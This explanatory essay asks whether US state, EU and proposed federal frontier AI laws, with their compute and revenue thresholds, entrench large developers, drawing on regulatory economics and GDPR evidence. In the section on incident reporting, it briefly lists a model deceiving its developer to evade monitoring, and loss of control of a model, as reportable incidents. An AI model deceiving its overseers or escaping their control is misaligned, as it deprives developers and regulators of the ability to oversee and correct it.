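# Whether obligations limited to the largest AI developers can act as competitive moats

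## What rules for the largest AI developers require and whom they cover

Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, mostly place their main duties on a few large developers. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, the European Union's AI Act sets a comparable threshold, and a bill in the US Congress would add a national version. The size limits address an old worry that safety rules may shut small firms out of the market, because large firms can more easily afford lawyers, auditors and compliance staff. Supporters reply that small firms are exempt. Critics answer that exempt firms may follow the rules anyway because customers or investors come to expect it, and that being regulated may become a mark of quality that exempt firms cannot show. They add that the rules may come to cover firms that were once exempt, either because technology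 advances or because lawmakers change the threshold.

Incumbents are firms already established in a market, and entrants are firms trying to get into it or grow within it. A barrier to entry is a cost that entrants bear and incumbents bear less or not at all. A competitive moat is a lasting advantage that protects incumbents from rivals; here it means one that regulation creates. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A threshold is the amount of compute, revenue or spending above which a duty applies. A covered developer is a company that meets a law's size tests and so bears its main duties. An exempt developer is a company that builds AI models but falls below those tests.

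### Five sets of rules

Most of the figures in the table come from four legislative texts: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025); the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote that state's RAISE Act; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed; and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced. The scope and duties in the EU row follow *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

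| Law | Who bears the main duties | Main duties | Who bears lighter duties | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Developers of a model above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, affiliates included | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk summaries with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Developers above 10²⁶ with less revenue: short transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation |
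| New York RAISE Act (amended March 2026, in effect from January 2027) | Same tests as California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; also a state filing and a share of the regulator's costs | As in California, without the whistleblower rules | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (signed July 2026, in effect from January 2027) | Same tests as California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit; framework and audit start in 2028 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | As in New York |
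| EU AI Act (enacted June 2024) | Providers of a model above 10²⁵ operations, or of one that the European AI Office designates; no revenue test | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Providers of general-purpose models from 10²³ operations: technical documentation, copyright policy | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
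| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (bill, July 2026) | Developers of a model above 10²⁶ operations that over 36 months had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development ("large"), or more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion ("very large"), affiliates included | Large: safety framework, yearly outside audit, incident reports. Very large: also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | Other developers above 10²⁶: incident reports | $1 million per violation per day |

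New York's governor signed the amendment to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a legislative tracker entry, and summaries from before then give different figures. The older text defined a large developer by compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's note, the amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

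The federal bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that it was introduced on July 23, 2026 and referred to two House committees the same day. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that a month later one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems. The bill's figures may change in later versions. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill would create a uniform national standard meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. If Congress passed it, the state thresholds might therefore matter less than they do now.

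### How the size tests work

The three state laws use nearly identical definitions. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. California and New York add that the company itself must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. A start-up that adapts another company's giant model with a little extra training therefore seems to fall outside the definition, though the sentence on counting modifications is loose enough to be disputed.

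A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", and bears the main duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same controller. All revenue counts, not only revenue from AI. A ten-person laboratory inside a conglomerate with enough revenue is therefore large if it trains a big enough model. An independent start-up that has raised and spent billions is not large if it has sold little, because funding and spending don't count towards the threshold.

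That start-up is exempt from the main duties, but it must still publish a short report when it releases a frontier model. The report must give the company's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model, meets this requirement. The start-up must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, it must also leave staff who work on such risks free to report dangers to the authorities.

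However, the penalty clauses in all three state laws apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that skipped its transparency report would break the law but would not face the fine. California's whistleblower rules are a partial exception, since an employee can sue any frontier developer over retaliation. CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers above $500 million in revenue, which is more accurate for the fines than for the duties. A developer that stays below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under any of the three laws, whatever its revenue.

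The EU threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the European AI Office, which oversees such models, can also designate smaller ones. A start-up with no sales would face the Act's strictest duties for such models if it trained one.

The FRONTIER Act combines revenue with spending. The revenue threshold at the lower tier is $50 million over three years, or less than $17 million a year, which a firm able to spend $1 billion on AI development in the same period will usually pass. Spending therefore mostly determines which firms the lower tier covers, and a well-funded start-up that escapes the main duties in California would probably bear them under the bill. The bill's test covers the preceding 36 months and is repeated on the first day of each month, whereas the state laws apply theirs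 once, to the previous calendar year.

All of these thresholds can change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, and the federal bill would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds by regulation. The California Legislature said in its findings that it meant to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

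### How many companies the rules reach

Outsiders have to estimate training compute, so any count of covered companies is an estimate too. The research group Epoch AI publishes compute estimates for a list of notable models. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the list had three models above 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concluded that the California and New York laws would in practice cover those two companies. Illinois uses the same tests, so the same count applies there.

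Two companies is almost certainly too low a count, because all three models date from 2025 and the leading developers have released stronger ones since. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists Anthropic as well as OpenAI among the firms that the Illinois law covers, yet Epoch's list had no Anthropic model above the line. Most likely, Epoch had no estimate that high for Anthropic's models, perhaps for lack of data, while the law depends on the actual number, which the developer knows. CSIS notes that only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and fundraising ability to keep increasing model size and capability, which gives a rough upper limit. This evidence can only narrow the count to somewhere between two companies and a handful.

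For Europe, CSIS counted models, not companies. In May 2026, around fifteen models fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations and three were larger, so about eighteen were in the EU's top tier. The number of companies is smaller because one company can have several models on the list. But the EU tier could include more firms that no US state would treat as large, because it has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test.

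Epoch's list implies that the federal bill would cover no more than two companies, since the compute threshold is the same, and this figure is equally uncertain. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, says it focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models" but gives no number. Even in California, coverage is not fully settled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists which companies such policies should cover among the design choices the state makes at the start of implementation.

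### The duties by weight

Publishing a safety framework is the lightest of the main duties. Under the state laws, a covered developer must describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behavior) from theft, how it responds to incidents, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. But the developer chooses the content and may redact trade secrets, and the state sets no limit on acceptable risk. Ziosi describes the California approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the means to check the companies' claims.

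This costs incumbents little because they were mostly doing it already. The California Legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported consistently. The law adds liability, since a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. That liability is modest, as a $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company it could apply to. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

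The federal bill is stricter on this point than the table shows. The Commerce Department would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, so developers would have less freedom over what their frameworks contain. Fines would also accrue daily, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). At the maximum rate, a 50-day violation could cost $50 million, which equals the bill's three-year revenue threshold for a large developer.

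How heavy incident reporting is depends almost entirely on what counts as an incident. In the state laws a "critical safety incident" is a rare event:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage
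- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

If only incidents involving death or injury count, a company might go years without filing a report. The U.S. House of Representatives bill drops that limit, so any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control, would have to be reported. A developer would then need systems to detect such events, which is an ongoing cost. The European regime also covers a broad range of incidents. Its Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show how they meet the Act's general duties, sets reporting deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to health, rights or property.

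New York and Illinois also require covered developers to register. Each developer must file a statement naming its owners and contact people, renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and pay a share of the state's cost of running the law. Because few developers are covered, each share may be a large fraction of the total, but the total is the cost of one small office. Both states will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which will not include exempt developers. This list is the closest any of these laws comes to an official label.

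Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a client note from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say this requirement goes significantly further than the California and New York laws. From January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large if that is later, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the company's internal controls and reports on whether it substantially complied. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

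The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law's framework and transparency rules, not whether its model is safe enough. The federal bill would require a similar yearly audit for large developers. Very large developers would also have to retain a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The standard is that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to fall short and it had not identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, so it would have good reason to be strict.

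Legislators have struggled to keep audit requirements in their bills. According to CSIS, California added a third-party audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, and New York dropped one from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. The European code includes outside evaluation, but a company can skip it if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if the company can't find qualified experts.

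Government control over release is the heaviest obligation, and the state laws give governments little of it. New York and Illinois forbid a covered developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. This resembles a license requirement, except that neither text sets a safety standard the filing must meet. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the fees owed. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down fully, and CSIS finds no such provision in the newer state bills. The EU's AI Act also goes further than the state laws. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 sets out the fines.

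The strongest US intervention so far came from outside these laws. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the federal government set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give it access to models before release. On June 12 it also issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive applied to specific models from one incumbent rather than to all developers above a size threshold.

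### Why the weight of a duty matters for a moat

A rule that covers only large developers imposes costs on incumbents, so it appears to help their smaller rivals. An incumbent gains from it only if at least one of the critics' three counterarguments is right, and in each case the gain depends on how demanding the rule is.

A start-up below the thresholds may still have to follow the state rules if a big customer insists on it. If the rules require a published framework, the start-up has to write one, and it can first read those that large developers have posted. If they require a yearly audit on the Illinois model, it has to pay an outside firm every year and give that firm's staff access to its files. Required approval before release would be worse still, because a government that reviews only covered developers may have no procedure for reviewing anyone else. A customer who wanted an approved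 model would then have to buy from an incumbent.

Similarly, a framework that any company can write and post does little for its author's reputation, whereas a good report from a federally licensed verifier might set a company apart. If the coverage threshold moves, newly covered firms take on whatever duties the law contains by then. Later extending California's rules to mid-sized firms would mostly add paperwork, while extending the federal bill's upper tier to them would give each firm a resident assessor with a say in whether its precautions are good enough.

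Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's note, argues that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard, because developers of advanced models operate in those states and nationwide. So far that standard consists mostly of publishing, reporting and filing, and the one outside audit it includes does not begin until 2028.

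## How compliance costs protect large firms and what an exemption changes

A company that publishes a safety framework has to write it, have lawyers check it and keep it current. That work takes about as long for a developer with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. The expense is a fixed compliance cost, meaning a cost of obeying a rule that does not grow with the size of the firm. Fixed costs are the main reason a rule that binds every firm in a market can help the largest ones.

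Suppose a rule costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue and 10% for one with $20 million. If the small developer would otherwise have earned a profit of $1.6 million (8% of revenue), it now loses $400,000. It can try to raise its prices, but its large rival has almost no reason to do the same, so customers may leave. Otherwise it has to grow quickly or close, and a founder who works this out in advance does not start the company.

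The minimum size a firm needs to survive therefore rises. A firm with a profit margin of 8% before the rule needs $25 million in revenue to cover a $2 million compliance cost, and a firm with a margin of 20% needs $10 million. As firms below that size leave the market or decide not to enter, the large developer faces fewer rivals who might undercut it, and it can charge more. If its customers stay, a price rise of 0.02% would cover the large developer's compliance cost.

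A purely fixed compliance cost protects the incumbent only if it keeps a rival out of the market. It doesn't change what a firm spends to serve one more customer, so a small firm that survives has no new reason to charge more or sell less. If every rival can absorb the cost, the incumbent spends $2 million and gains no protection from competition.

### Why a large firm might welcome a costly rule

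Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually seek their own regulation and that it mainly serves them. If a politically powerful industry won a subsidy, new firms would enter to share the money, so control over entry better protects existing firms' gains. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had used its power over insurance for new banks to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60%. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell for decades even though freight grew and regulators received more than 5,000 applications a year.

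In all three cases, an agency could bar a newcomer from the market. The state AI laws give no agency a comparable power, so these cases are better evidence about licensing than about a duty to publish documents.

Stigler's theory also gives a reason to expect exemptions. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and regulation tends to favor them relative to their size. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received 3.8%. A threshold that exempts small AI developers fits that pattern. The theory therefore doesn't predict that incumbents always get the rules that suit them best.

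According to an anniversary assessment in ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, Stigler overclaimed. The economist Sam Peltzman's milder version is easier to defend. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) recounts his point that rules that do protect health or safety can still favor large firms. Such rules can create a moat that nobody planned. Established drug companies, for example, handle the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective far better than small innovators do. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

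Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a large firm might accept a cost to itself. Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small firms, each of which sells as much as it profitably can at that price. The dominant firm sells whatever is left:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here x is the dominant firm's output, D is total demand at price p, S is the fringe's supply, and a is any action that raises the fringe's costs. When a goes up, the fringe supplies less at every price, so the dominant firm can sell the same amount as before at a higher price. The dominant firm is certain to profit if this price rise exceeds the rise in its own average cost.

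The size of the price rise depends on how strongly small firms and customers react to prices. If ΔMC is the increase in a small firm's cost of producing one more unit, S′ is the response of fringe supply to price and |D′| is the response of demand, the price rise at unchanged output is

Δp = ΔMC × S′ / (S′ + |D′|)

When the two responses are equal, an extra dollar of cost per unit for the small firms raises the price by 50 cents. The dominant firm then gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than 50 cents. If customers would stop buying at the slightest increase, the price cannot rise and the dominant firm gains nothing. In the model, fixed costs instead affect the number of small firms, because a large enough rise in average cost makes some leave and deters others from entering.

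Salop and Scheffman contrast raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to take losses first, and it can profit even if the rivals survive. They cite the Pennington antitrust case, where one economist's analysis found that an industry-wide wage contract hurt small firms more than large ones because the small firms relied more on labor. They also list product standards and government regulation as possible ways to raise rivals' costs. A mandatory standard may exclude rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing. The major AI developers were close to that position before SB 53, since safety frameworks were already common practice among them.

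The theory that firms can profit by deliberately raising their rivals' costs is disputed. A 1990 critique in a journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it no more valid than the predatory-pricing theories that economists had widely discarded. But a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue whether or not larger firms intend to harm their rivals.

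### What the exemption does to the numbers

Governments have long dealt with this problem by giving small firms lighter rules, a practice known as regulatory tiering. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) cites work on it by Brock and Evans from 1985. Tiering has a drawback, because it gives firms a reason to stay below the size at which duties begin. But it removes the largest burdens in the example, as the following table shows for an exemption below $500 million in revenue.

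| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as share of revenue, with exemption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent | $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Covered challenger | $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Small developer | $20 million | 10% | 0% |

With the exemption, the small developer pays nothing and the incumbent still pays $2 million. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, ΔMC for exempt rivals is zero and their average cost doesn't rise either, so the incumbent bears the cost without gaining a higher market price. A rule that exempts rivals can therefore raise their costs only indirectly.

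A revenue threshold also limits the cost of compliance as a share of revenue. If a $2 million duty starts at $500 million in revenue, no firm pays more than 0.4% of the revenue that brought it under the rule. The limit is much higher under the FRONTIER Act's lower tier, which starts at $50 million in revenue over three years. For a firm at that threshold, $2 million a year would be about 12% of revenue, though only 0.6% of the $1 billion it must also have spent on AI to qualify. The EU's test sets no such limit, because a start-up without sales could face the full cost.

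The $600 million challenger pays the same amount as the incumbent, which is about seventeen times as much relative to revenue, and it also competes with exempt developers who pay nothing. At $2 million a year this hardly matters, since a challenger with a 10% margin would see its profit fall from $60 million to $58 million. But if outside audits, a licensed verifier and the staff to deal with both came to $60 million a year, the challenger would lose its entire profit, while the incumbent would pay 0.6% of revenue. Smaller covered firms would then face the same disadvantage that the exemption removed for small firms.

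The example overstates the gap somewhat, because real compliance costs are not entirely fixed. A large developer releases more models, examines more incidents and trains more staff. If the incumbent's bill were $10 million instead of $2 million, the challenger's relative burden would be about three times the incumbent's, rather than seventeen times.

### What happened under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data and gives small firms little relief. It covers any company that processes the data of EU residents, wherever the company is based. The maximum fine is 4% of annual worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. All companies with less than €500 million in revenue therefore face the same €20 million maximum, which is a larger share of revenue for smaller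 firms.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media tools. Their sample was just over 27,000 scannable sites, drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. A program opened each home page 14 times between May and December 2018, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded every outside vendor the page contacted. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR took effect and 12.4 a week later, a drop of 15%. About three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline.

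Websites tended to keep Google and Facebook and drop other vendors. The study measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. The index is near zero when a market has many tiny firms and 10,000 when it has a monopoly. It rose 17% in a week across all vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25% in advertising. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. With Google and Facebook excluded, concentration among the remaining vendors fell by 6%, so other large vendors apparently did not benefit from their size.

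By the end of 2018 the number of vendors and the overall index had returned to their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6% more concentrated. The recovery is hard to interpret because vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the GDPR, so without the law it might have ended 2018 higher still. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have become less careful about complying. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the deadline, and they had no unaffected group of sites for comparison because the GDPR changed behavior outside Europe too. They therefore trusted the one-week results most. They did not observe prices, so they couldn't determine whether Google or Facebook could charge more.

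Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. The short-run finding is therefore fairly solid, but it doesn't clearly show that fixed compliance costs caused the rise, because the immediate cause was that websites used fewer vendors and kept the largest ones. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may favor a large vendor because its product is better or because its compliance is better and lowers their own legal risk. An exemption for small vendors would not have removed the second reason and might have strengthened it.

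The app market offers a closer test. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store each quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared per quarter before the GDPR, and around 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it took effect. Over several quarters the store lost about a third of its apps, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47%. Of 650 German app developers surveyed for the study, 85% named administrative burdens as a challenge of the GDPR. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already developed.

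The departing apps had few users, with a combined market share of about 3.3% on average, so their loss alone did little harm. The missing apps that would otherwise have entered the market mattered more, because developers can't reliably predict which app will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps did. Janßen and colleagues used a model of how users choose among apps to estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit users got from the app market by about a third. Their baseline estimate assumes that the missing apps were a random sample of all apps.

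Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) dispute the figure for app departures. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and in 2018 it removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. The number of apps in its store fell by 116,654 in one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's App Store, which had always removed old apps, saw no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had judged that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to matter, but the Oxford researchers say that Janßen's group missed this change.

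The objection is strong against the figure for departures but weaker against the one for new apps, since Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store. However, in the year after the GDPR, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with between 38% and 50% in six countries outside the EU. A law with worldwide reach could explain this pattern, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would explain it equally well. The drop of roughly half in new apps is the best evidence here that a rule without exemptions can keep entrants out, though it relies more on timing than on a controlled comparison.

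Two differences limit what the GDPR evidence implies for AI. The GDPR reduced income as well as adding costs. Of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising, 38% reported lower revenue. A duty to publish a safety framework does not affect how a developer earns money. Many apps are also cheap to make, so even a modest legal bill can exceed what the maker expects to earn.

### Compliance costs across firms of different sizes

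Trebbi and colleagues measured compliance costs across the whole US economy, where many rules exempt small businesses. They scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each one relates to regulation, then combined the scores with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces for 2002 to 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill that goes to regulatory work. The average was between 1.3% and 3.3%, depending on how broadly they defined such work.

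The share spent on compliance rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then declined. It was about 47% higher at mid-sized firms than at the smallest firms, and 18% higher than at the largest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions for small firms and the decline to fixed costs, because large firms can hand the work to specialists instead of spreading it among many employees. They found no evidence that inspectors treating firms of different sizes differently played a role.

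The worked example shows the same pattern, in which the exempt firm has no compliance costs, the firm just above the threshold has the highest costs relative to its size, and the largest firm has low ones. Mid-sized firms are at a real but modest disadvantage to the largest. Compliance costs are only a few percent of the wage bill, so an 18% difference in that share is well under one percentage point.

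The measure probably understates the obstacle for newcomers, though. It covers only existing firms, so it misses companies that never started because of regulation. It doesn't separately capture the one-time cost of learning the rules, building compliance systems and getting to know the regulators, which Trebbi and colleagues acknowledge may be a substantial barrier. It also leaves out work by outside lawyers and accountants. In surveys, that work made up only 3% of compliance costs in finance and 9% in manufacturing, but the share might be larger for a newly covered AI developer, since Illinois, for example, requires a yearly outside audit.

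### Compliance costs beside the cost of a frontier model

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that compliance would cost AI developers a small fraction of what development costs, but gives no figure. Belfield reasons that an organization's capacity to deal with regulators probably grows with its resources, including its computing power. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (*The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*) points out that training a cutting-edge model costs millions of dollars and usually requires specialized hardware. A compute threshold can therefore single out potentially dangerous models without burdening small companies, universities or individual researchers.

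*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million and projected that a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027 if trends held. The illustrative $2 million compliance cost is 2% of the lower figure and 0.2% of the higher one. To reach 10% of a billion-dollar training run, compliance would have to cost $100 million, enough to employ 200 people for a year at $500,000 each. Writing a framework, publishing reports and filing a statement should take far fewer people.

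Compliance costs are a smaller fraction of the full cost of development than of the training bill alone. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, estimates of training compute usually count only the final run and leave out earlier tests and later improvements. Developers also pay for salaries and for serving users.

Measuring compliance costs against training costs understates the burden, however, because a company pays for a training run once and for compliance every year. Its survival depends on the money coming in from customers or investors, not on the size of its largest expense. For a developer that spends $1 billion and sells $50 million worth of services, the same $2 million duty would equal 0.2% of spending but 4% of revenue. Investors who had agreed to cover the $1 billion would probably cover the $2 million too.

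Regulatory delays could cost a developer more than the staff time spent on compliance. Stigler cites a finding by Robert Gerwig that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5% to 6% more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delays. The scheme in *Certified Safe* would require a developer to get approval before training a model and again before releasing it. The report lists the burden on innovation among the five main challenges in implementing the scheme. During a three-month review, a large developer could keep selling its existing models, while a start-up whose first product was under review would have to pay its staff without earning anything. The same delay would therefore be much harder on the start-up. The state laws do not require developers to wait for a review like this.

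### Whether capital, chips and talent already keep entrants out

According to Janßen and colleagues, a developer launches a product if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of creating it. A regulation that adds to this cost prevents only launches that would otherwise have been barely worthwhile. When the original cost is small, as with a phone app, many products may fall into that group. When it is $1 billion, an extra $2 million a year only slightly raises the revenue needed to justify a launch. An investor who can't tell whether a new model will bring in $500 million or $5 billion is unlikely to base the decision on that extra cost.

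The other barriers are high. Belfield expected that frontier training runs could require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and argued that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise that much. The most advanced chips are scarce, and many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Belfield concluded that governments could focus on five to ten of the biggest companies in the world. A company also needs people who know how to run training on thousands of chips at once, and the established developers already employ many of them.

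Belfield's claim about start-ups may be too strong. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, and the Illinois law now covers it. But it got there by raising enormous sums, which supports the view that capital is the main barrier to entry.

R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes the market similarly but draws a different conclusion. A handful of firms control the chips and the data. More users give a company more data, which improves its product and attracts still more users, and business customers complain of high switching costs. The essay argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to these firms for advice and end up with guardrails that "double as moats."

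If the market is as closed as the essay claims, though, regulation can't have done much to close it. The argument would be stronger if it identified entrants who had the money, chips and staff to compete but gave up because of the rules. It also doesn't distinguish between a rule that binds everyone and one that exempts small firms, even though fixed compliance costs affect competition very differently in the two cases.

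A small extra cost can still do harm in a market with high natural barriers. If only five companies can afford to compete, losing one matters far more than losing one app among millions. A rule that is very unlikely to deter a challenger could therefore do serious damage if it does. This risk deserves more attention if the duties become heavier, because a challenger already short of money may have trouble raising even a few percent more.

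The other barriers are much lower away from the frontier. Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that, about every nine months, better algorithms contribute as much as doubling the training budget would, so a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Paying the illustrative $2 million would raise costs by 40% for a company that spends $5 million in total to develop a specialized model. A fixed cost could easily determine whether such a firm enters the market, as it may have done for phone apps.

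Developers of that kind fall below 10²⁶ operations, so the three state laws impose no duties on them. The exemption therefore mainly helps firms that are not trying to build the largest models. It matters less to firms that are, because computing power costs them far more than complying with the present duties. The argument that fixed compliance costs create a moat is strongest for a covered challenger facing much heavier duties than the states now impose, or for a European start-up that crosses the compute threshold before it has anything to sell.

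## How compute, revenue and spending tests exempt different firms

The same start-up can be covered by one law and exempt under another, depending on whether the law measures compute, revenue or spending.

Four hypothetical firms show how much the choice of test matters. The large lab sells AI services around the world. The funded lab has raised several billion dollars but has not released a product. The fine-tuner is a small company that takes an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) and trains it a little further for use by law firms. The retailer has trained one large model of its own to run a shopping assistant.

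| Firm | Annual revenue | Compute of its model | Cost of that training run | AI research spending per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large lab | $10 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | $8 billion |
| Funded lab | None | 2 × 10²⁶ | $200 million | $1.5 billion |
| Fine-tuner | $20 million | 10²⁴, on top of an open model of 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $1 million | $5 million |
| Retailer | $150 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $120 million | $250 million |

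The training costs assume that 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, a rough estimate used in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). The next table shows which firms would bear the main duties under seven tests.

| Test | Large lab | Funded lab | Fine-tuner | Retailer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute above 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered | Depends on whose compute counts | Covered |
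| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Training cost above $100 million | Covered | Covered | Depends on whose costs count | Covered |
| AI research above $1 billion a year | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Compute and revenue (the three state laws) | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Compute and yearly AI research | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
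| Compute, revenue and AI spending over three years (FRONTIER Act, lower tier) | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

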